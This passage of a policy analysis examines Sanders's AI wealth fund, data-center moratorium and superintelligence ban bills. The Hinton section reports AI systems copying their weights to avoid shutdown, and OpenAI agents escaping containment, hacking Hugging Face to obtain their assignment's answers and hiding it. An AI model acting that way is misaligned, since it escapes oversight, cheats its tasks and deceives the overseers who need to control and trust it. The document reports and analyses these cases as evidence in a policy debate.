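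Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but a company would also have to give the fund a share for every share it later issued to others, including its own employees. If the company sold $10 billion of new stock and its value rose by that amount, the fund would gain $5 billion at the other owners' expense without paying anything. AI developers that depend on selling stock would have good reason to borrow instead.

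Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. AT&T had about two years to break up in the 1980s, and its local telephone companies were easier to detach than the AI inside a search engine or an office program.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. With exactly half the votes, it could block a shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone. The president would nominate the members, subject to Senate confirmation, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker draw up. No more than four members could belong to one party. If the bill were law in January, Democratic leaders would write both lists and Trump would choose from them. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the Supreme Court has weakened such protections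 in recent years.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, promises an initial payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America from a 5% annual payout. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people. This yearly sum was reported in some headlines as $1,000 a month, which would cost more than $4 trillion a year and use up the fund in under two years.

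The $7 trillion figure is based on June valuations, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. A fund a quarter smaller would be worth $5.25 trillion and would pay out about $262 billion, or about $770 per person.

The payments also depend on the companies having cash to distribute. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year but does not guarantee it, and no payout may require selling shares. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. The fund would own half of each company, so for it to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends. The S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. AI companies pay far less than that, and they now spend the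 money they would need on data centers.

Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, quotes Sanders's answer to questions about profits: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The Treasury would not risk money buying shares, but existing shareholders, many of them ordinary savers, would lose part of the value of their holdings. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that a handful of technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500's value. If half of that value lay in businesses the bill covers, someone with $100,000 in an index fund would lose about $10,000.

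In return, each American's share of a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,000, though nobody could sell it. On these assumptions, anyone with less than about $200,000 in stocks would gain more than they lost. Most people have less than that, because the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the stock. The calculation holds only if the companies are worth as much after the government takes half the votes as they were before.

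### Profit, public goals and competition

The annual payment might be smaller than today's share prices suggest. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue those goals against the company's financial interests without being sued by shareholders. American Action Forum argues that fear of government retribution would push the other directors to do the same. Sanders could answer that this is the purpose of the bill, since he wants someone on the board who can stop a decision that would eliminate many jobs. But investors set today's prices expecting these companies to pursue profit, so the more often the commission puts other goals first, the smaller the payment will be.

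In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders share the senator's aims but expect a government that profits from AI companies to relax their rules, tolerate mistreatment of workers and push AI into places it doesn't belong. They point to Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy.

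They wrote before Sanders released the bill's text, which addresses some of their concerns. The bill would bar commissioners from owning AI stock, and it does not list maximizing returns among their goals. But Congress writes the rules for AI, and its members would hear from voters whenever the checks shrank. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and the size of that dividend has dominated the state's politics for years. The payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

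The essay proposes taxing AI companies for revenue and building publicly run AI models to compete with theirs. That would avoid the conflict of interest but give the public no vote inside the companies. The essay's example of a public model, Switzerland's Apertus, is far less capable than the leading private ones.

American Action Forum argues that the bill raises a competition problem because the same commission would have representatives on the boards of rival companies. Federal law generally bars one person from being a director of two competitors. The think tank goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since index-fund managers already hold large stakes in competing firms, though none of them owns half of every company in an industry. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct. That creates a problem for Sanders, who says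 the public must be able to slow AI down. If the commission slowed one company, its rivals would get ahead, but slowing all of them together looks a lot like coordination.

### A tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners for private property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer in court.

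In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend Sanders's plan to collect stock from AI companies as a tax. They had proposed a similar tax in an article before Sanders introduced his version. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds, and argue that Congress can likewise collect a tax in stock.

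In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), however, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, without paying for it. The justices said the oyster case was different because wild oysters originally belonged to Maryland.

The raisin program was a marketing regulation, not a tax, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it may give legal weight to the bill's opening claim that AI is "a public resource" built from humanity's books, art and code. If that claim is right, the public would be collecting something it already partly owned. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute rejects the comparison with resource funds because Alaska and Norway drew on resources their governments already owned or controlled.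 The bill would also take half of chip factories and robot makers as well as chatbot companies, though the public-resource argument is much stronger for a chatbot trained on other people's writing.

### What Altman, Anthropic and Trump have proposed

Sanders cites AI companies in support of his idea, but they have endorsed much milder versions. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he favored public equity but could not support 50%. OpenAI may give the government 5% and hopes other AI labs will do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in July that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part.

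The Next Web (2026) calculated that a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. That is about $125 per American, and a 5% annual payout on it would be about $6 each.

Anthropic has listed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has emphasized taxes more. He wrote in June that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, the government could pay for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax.

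Trump likes the idea of a public stake, which he said would "make 'em rich," according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts Trump's voluntary deals with Sanders's compulsory tax. Trump's administration had released no details by July, and his cabinet was divided. Munis reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government-seeded investment accounts for children.

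Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach a form of corruption, in which companies give the president stock and he holds off on regulating them. They expect the shares to carry no votes and note that a later administration could undo the deal. They offer no proof of such a bargain, and Altman says he wants the public to share in AI's gains. But Schneier's warning applies more strongly to a small, nonvoting stake than to Sanders's plan, because the government would profit when the companies grew but gain no new power to restrain them.

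## Hinton's warnings, the data-center moratorium and the superintelligence ban

Sanders's plans for shorter hours, new taxes and shared ownership assume that people will still control AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton doubts that they will, and over the past year Sanders has moved toward that view.

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the software that learns from examples and underlies today's AI. Combs writes in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* that Hinton and his student Alex Krizhevsky showed at the University of Toronto in 2012 how well such a network could identify images, and that Google soon bought Hinton's startup. Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

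### The conversation at Georgetown

On November 18, 2025, six weeks after his staff published their jobs forecast, Sanders interviewed Hinton before an audience at Georgetown University in Washington. Both expected AI to hurt working people most. Hinton argued that workers replaced by earlier machines could usually find other work, but that if AI becomes as smart as people, "any job they might do can be done by AI" (Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service, *AI*). He gave call centers as an example of where this has begun.

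The argument depends on AI being cheap and plentiful as well as smart. Chips and electricity are limited, so companies would use AI first where it earned the most and might still hire people for other work, perhaps at much lower pay. Some customers will also prefer a human nurse or bartender. Hinton's premise is therefore a better reason to expect falling wages than to expect no jobs at all.

He also asked how technology companies will recover the roughly $1 trillion they are putting into data centers and chips. Subscriptions will bring in some of it, he said, but a main source will be selling AI that does people's work for less. "And so these guys are really betting on AI replacing people," The Hoya, a Georgetown student newspaper, quotes him as saying.

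By a rough calculation, investors in that bet need about $300 billion a year on top of running costs if they want a 10% annual return and the equipment lasts five years. If AI sells for half the wages it replaces, it has to replace $600 billion in wages, or about 5% of what American employers pay. That would be a painful loss, but much smaller than the loss of three jobs in five that Sanders's staff forecast. The companies could also earn part of the money by making existing workers more productive.

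Sanders and Hinton disagreed about why the owners are taking this path. Sanders said that men like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos want even more wealth and power. According to Combs, Hinton thought many of them had not yet realized that people without wages can't buy what their companies sell. If Hinton is right, some owners might change course once they see the problem. But mass unemployment would not necessarily ruin their companies, which could still sell to the rich, to governments and to one another. Sanders therefore has reason to rely on laws rather than on owners changing their minds.

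Sanders and Hinton differed more deeply over control. Sanders said the struggle is over "who controls it and who benefits from it." Hinton warned that eventually nobody may control AI. He argued that an AI agent that can set its own subgoals will work out that it must keep running to finish its task, and that more power would help. He compared this to politicians who set out to do good and soon decide they need more control. In his view, turning the system off won't work because it will be able to persuade the person at the switch not to.

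Hinton said that some AI systems had already tried to avoid shutdown by copying their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to other computers. Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide what they were doing. The incident supports Hinton's claim that agents will seek access nobody gave them. It is weaker evidence of a drive to survive, because one agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

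If Hinton is right, public ownership offers limited protection. The public wealth fund that Sanders later proposed could use its votes to press a company to shut down a system, but that would help only while the company could still shut it down.

Neither man opposed AI itself. Hinton said universities should teach students to use it well instead of excluding it. Sanders said it could personalize education, expand health care and speed the move to cleaner energy, though he thought its current owners were unlikely to use it that way, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025).

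### What the moratorium would halt

In December 2025, a month after the Georgetown event, Sanders called for a national halt to data-center construction. He introduced a bill to impose one, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, so Sanders could not bring it to a vote even if he chaired HELP. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January.

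The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data center as any site, regardless of size, used to develop or run AI models "at scale." The definition also includes any site, whatever its use, that has a peak load above 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 16,000 homes, and either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Both features are common in AI data centers because AI chips run hot and sit close together.

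Suppose a bank runs a 30-megawatt data center that processes card payments on air-cooled, 8-kilowatt racks. It is larger than the threshold but has neither feature, so the bank could keep building. If it installed one 25-kilowatt rack to detect fraud, the whole site might qualify, and the bank would have to stop any further construction or upgrading. The definition would treat some other sites just as oddly:

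| Hypothetical site | Peak power | Racks and cooling | Use | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 30 MW | 8 kW, air | Card payments | No |
| Bank with one dense rack | 30 MW | One at 25 kW, air | Payments and fraud checks | Probably |
| Weather service | 25 MW | Liquid | Forecasts without AI | Yes |
| Small AI company | 5 MW | Liquid | Running a chatbot | Only if "at scale" |

The halt would begin the day the bill became law and apply to half-finished buildings as well as new ones. Existing data centers could keep running. The bill does not define "upgrading," so replacing worn-out chips with newer ones might be illegal.

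### How the moratorium would end

Before building could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that meet a long list of conditions. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release to ensure they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity." Workers would have to share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread AI companies' wealth.

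The laws would also have to set rules for later data centers. These centers could not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs at prevailing wages, with apprenticeships and project labor agreements (contracts that set terms for a whole construction project). Affected communities could reject a proposed center.

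Finally, one of these laws would have to state expressly that the moratorium is over. This clause matters most in practice, because one Congress can't bind the next. A future Congress could end the moratorium in a single sentence without meeting the other conditions, which amount to a list of Sanders's demands.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws. The ban would take effect immediately, before the United States had such laws. Few if any countries would qualify for exports, so Britain and Japan, as well as China, would probably lose access to American AI hardware.

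### Leverage, local costs and China

The moratorium would give Sanders leverage because the AI industry, which can now keep building if Congress does nothing, would need a new law to build anything. Passing that law would normally require 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so 41 senators could hold out for better terms. The industry now spends heavily to prevent regulation, but under the moratorium it would have a strong reason to help write it.

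A second argument is that companies cannot easily slow down alone. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to support a slowdown if others joined. The halt would apply to every American company at once. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, since inspectors can find a large building with its own power lines much more easily than they can find software.

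Local costs are the most concrete part of the case. The sponsors blame data centers for rising electric bills, and the bill's findings describe a planned site in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers. But state regulators can make the data center pay instead, which would cost the country far less than stopping construction everywhere.

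The main objection to the moratorium is that companies would build their data centers abroad. Sanders intends the export ban to prevent this and to push other governments toward similar laws. The ban would make moving much harder because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. But it would also cut those companies off from most foreign buyers and give the buyers a reason to turn to Chinese suppliers. The ban would exert less pressure if those suppliers improved.

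China could keep building with its own chips in any case. The sponsors reply that a race to eliminate jobs or build an uncontrollable system is not worth winning. Their reply is persuasive if the danger is as great as Hinton fears, since an American lead would not make an uncontrollable system safe. But it is a weak answer to people who worry mainly about Chinese military or economic power.

Critics can also argue that the conditions are vague enough to make the halt permanent, because no data center avoids all environmental harm and no law can prevent all job displacement. Sanders could reply that Congress rather than a court would decide when to lift the halt. But the 41 senators who give him leverage could also block a reasonable compromise, perhaps for years.

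If the moratorium caused a shortage of computing power, it would raise the value of existing data centers, many of which belong to the companies Sanders criticizes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could charge more for the capacity they already have, while new competitors could not build their own. Construction workers, including union members, would lose jobs immediately, before AI had displaced them.

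The moratorium also would not stop AI from improving. A 20-megawatt site could hold around 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. That is the threshold for an advanced model in Sanders's later superintelligence bill. The largest existing data centers are many times bigger.

### Polls and the November votes

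Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Gallup found 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, and nearly half oppose them strongly. A poll from the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute found that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier.

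Voters acted on these worries in November 2026, passing 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to Giella. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. News outlets differ on which measures to include, but both counts show the industry losing nearly everywhere. More than 100 communities had already passed moratoriums by March, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

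Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message," but it is less clear whether voters want a national halt. People can oppose a data center in their own town without wanting to stop construction across the country, and the measures restricted building in different ways. The votes better support the part of his bill that would let communities reject a project. They also show a weakness in acting town by town, since a developer that loses one vote can try the next county.

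### The superintelligence ban

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to limit AI systems themselves, rather than the data centers covered by the moratorium. They pointed to the escaped OpenAI agents and to past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outgrew its safeguards. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to honor those promises.

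Sanders then invited senators from both parties to a private, hour-long briefing on September 16. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that the speakers would be Hinton, the MIT researcher Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reported that Hinton warned as he left that there was "maybe a year" to set limits.

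That week, one Republican senator blocked another's attempt to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system. Hinton told CNN that such a "kill switch" will not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). This fits what he said at Georgetown about persuasive machines, and it supports stopping their development earlier.

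Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power.

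Developers would also have to stop work, for a time, on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed that mark in 2023, so the pause would cover every leading developer. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, would have to submit plans before developing a system, and could not release it without approval.

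The pause has no deadline, and the president could affect its length. President Trump, who opposes strict AI rules, could quickly staff the department with people who would write weak ones. A president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to that for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolving the business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and work with the State Department on international bans.

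### Human-level AI and the definition

The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Critics could fairly object that this banned human-level AI, not just superintelligence. Under the September 23 version, a system must exceed human performance in most domains to be covered.

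The narrower wording resolves much of that objection but does not solve the jobs problem. An AI only as good as a human accountant could still replace the accountant. Hinton argues that displaced workers will have nowhere to go once AI becomes as smart as people, and the final definition would allow such AI.

Much would also depend on which people the department compared models with. Today's models beat an average adult on many written exams, but the best public model still falls short of professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. If progress continues at its pace since 2025, the best model could soon match or beat them on more than half. A company might not know whether its new model was illegal until after training it.

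The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," including the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current models can deceive people in tests, so a strict reading of the ban could cover products that more than a billion people use. Casar said, however, that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

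The permanent ban is also stricter than the one Hinton has supported. In October 2025, he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Sanders bill has no such conditions, so its ban would stay in force until Congress repealed it, even if scientists solved the safety problem.

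Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Scholz said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but called for "a more measured approach."

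Others in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry sets safety limits by its own tolerance for risk. Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan did not give up his missiles before the talks, whereas Sanders would pause American development first. Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot." If so, the United States could pause briefly and stay ahead, but China could catch up during an open-ended pause before the two countries reached a deal.

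### The December speech

On December 1, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI is a "national emergency" and called for a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence. A year earlier, at Georgetown, he had said the fight was over who controls AI. Now he said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than humans and saw "a real possibility" that it could escape human control. He acknowledged that he is not an expert and that the fears may be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry."

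He cited recent outages in banking, air travel and email as possible early signs of "catastrophic breakdowns." The outages are weak evidence for a ban, since the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks and nobody has shown that a rogue AI caused them. The July attack on Hugging Face is much more relevant.

Sanders also argued that a state would close a restaurant whose food made people sick. But inspectors usually close restaurants after somebody falls ill, and Sanders wants Congress to act before a disaster. Drug regulation is a closer comparison, because a company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Tegmark has called for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The bill's approval system would work similarly, but its permanent ban would not, since the FDA can approve a drug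 once the evidence is good enough.
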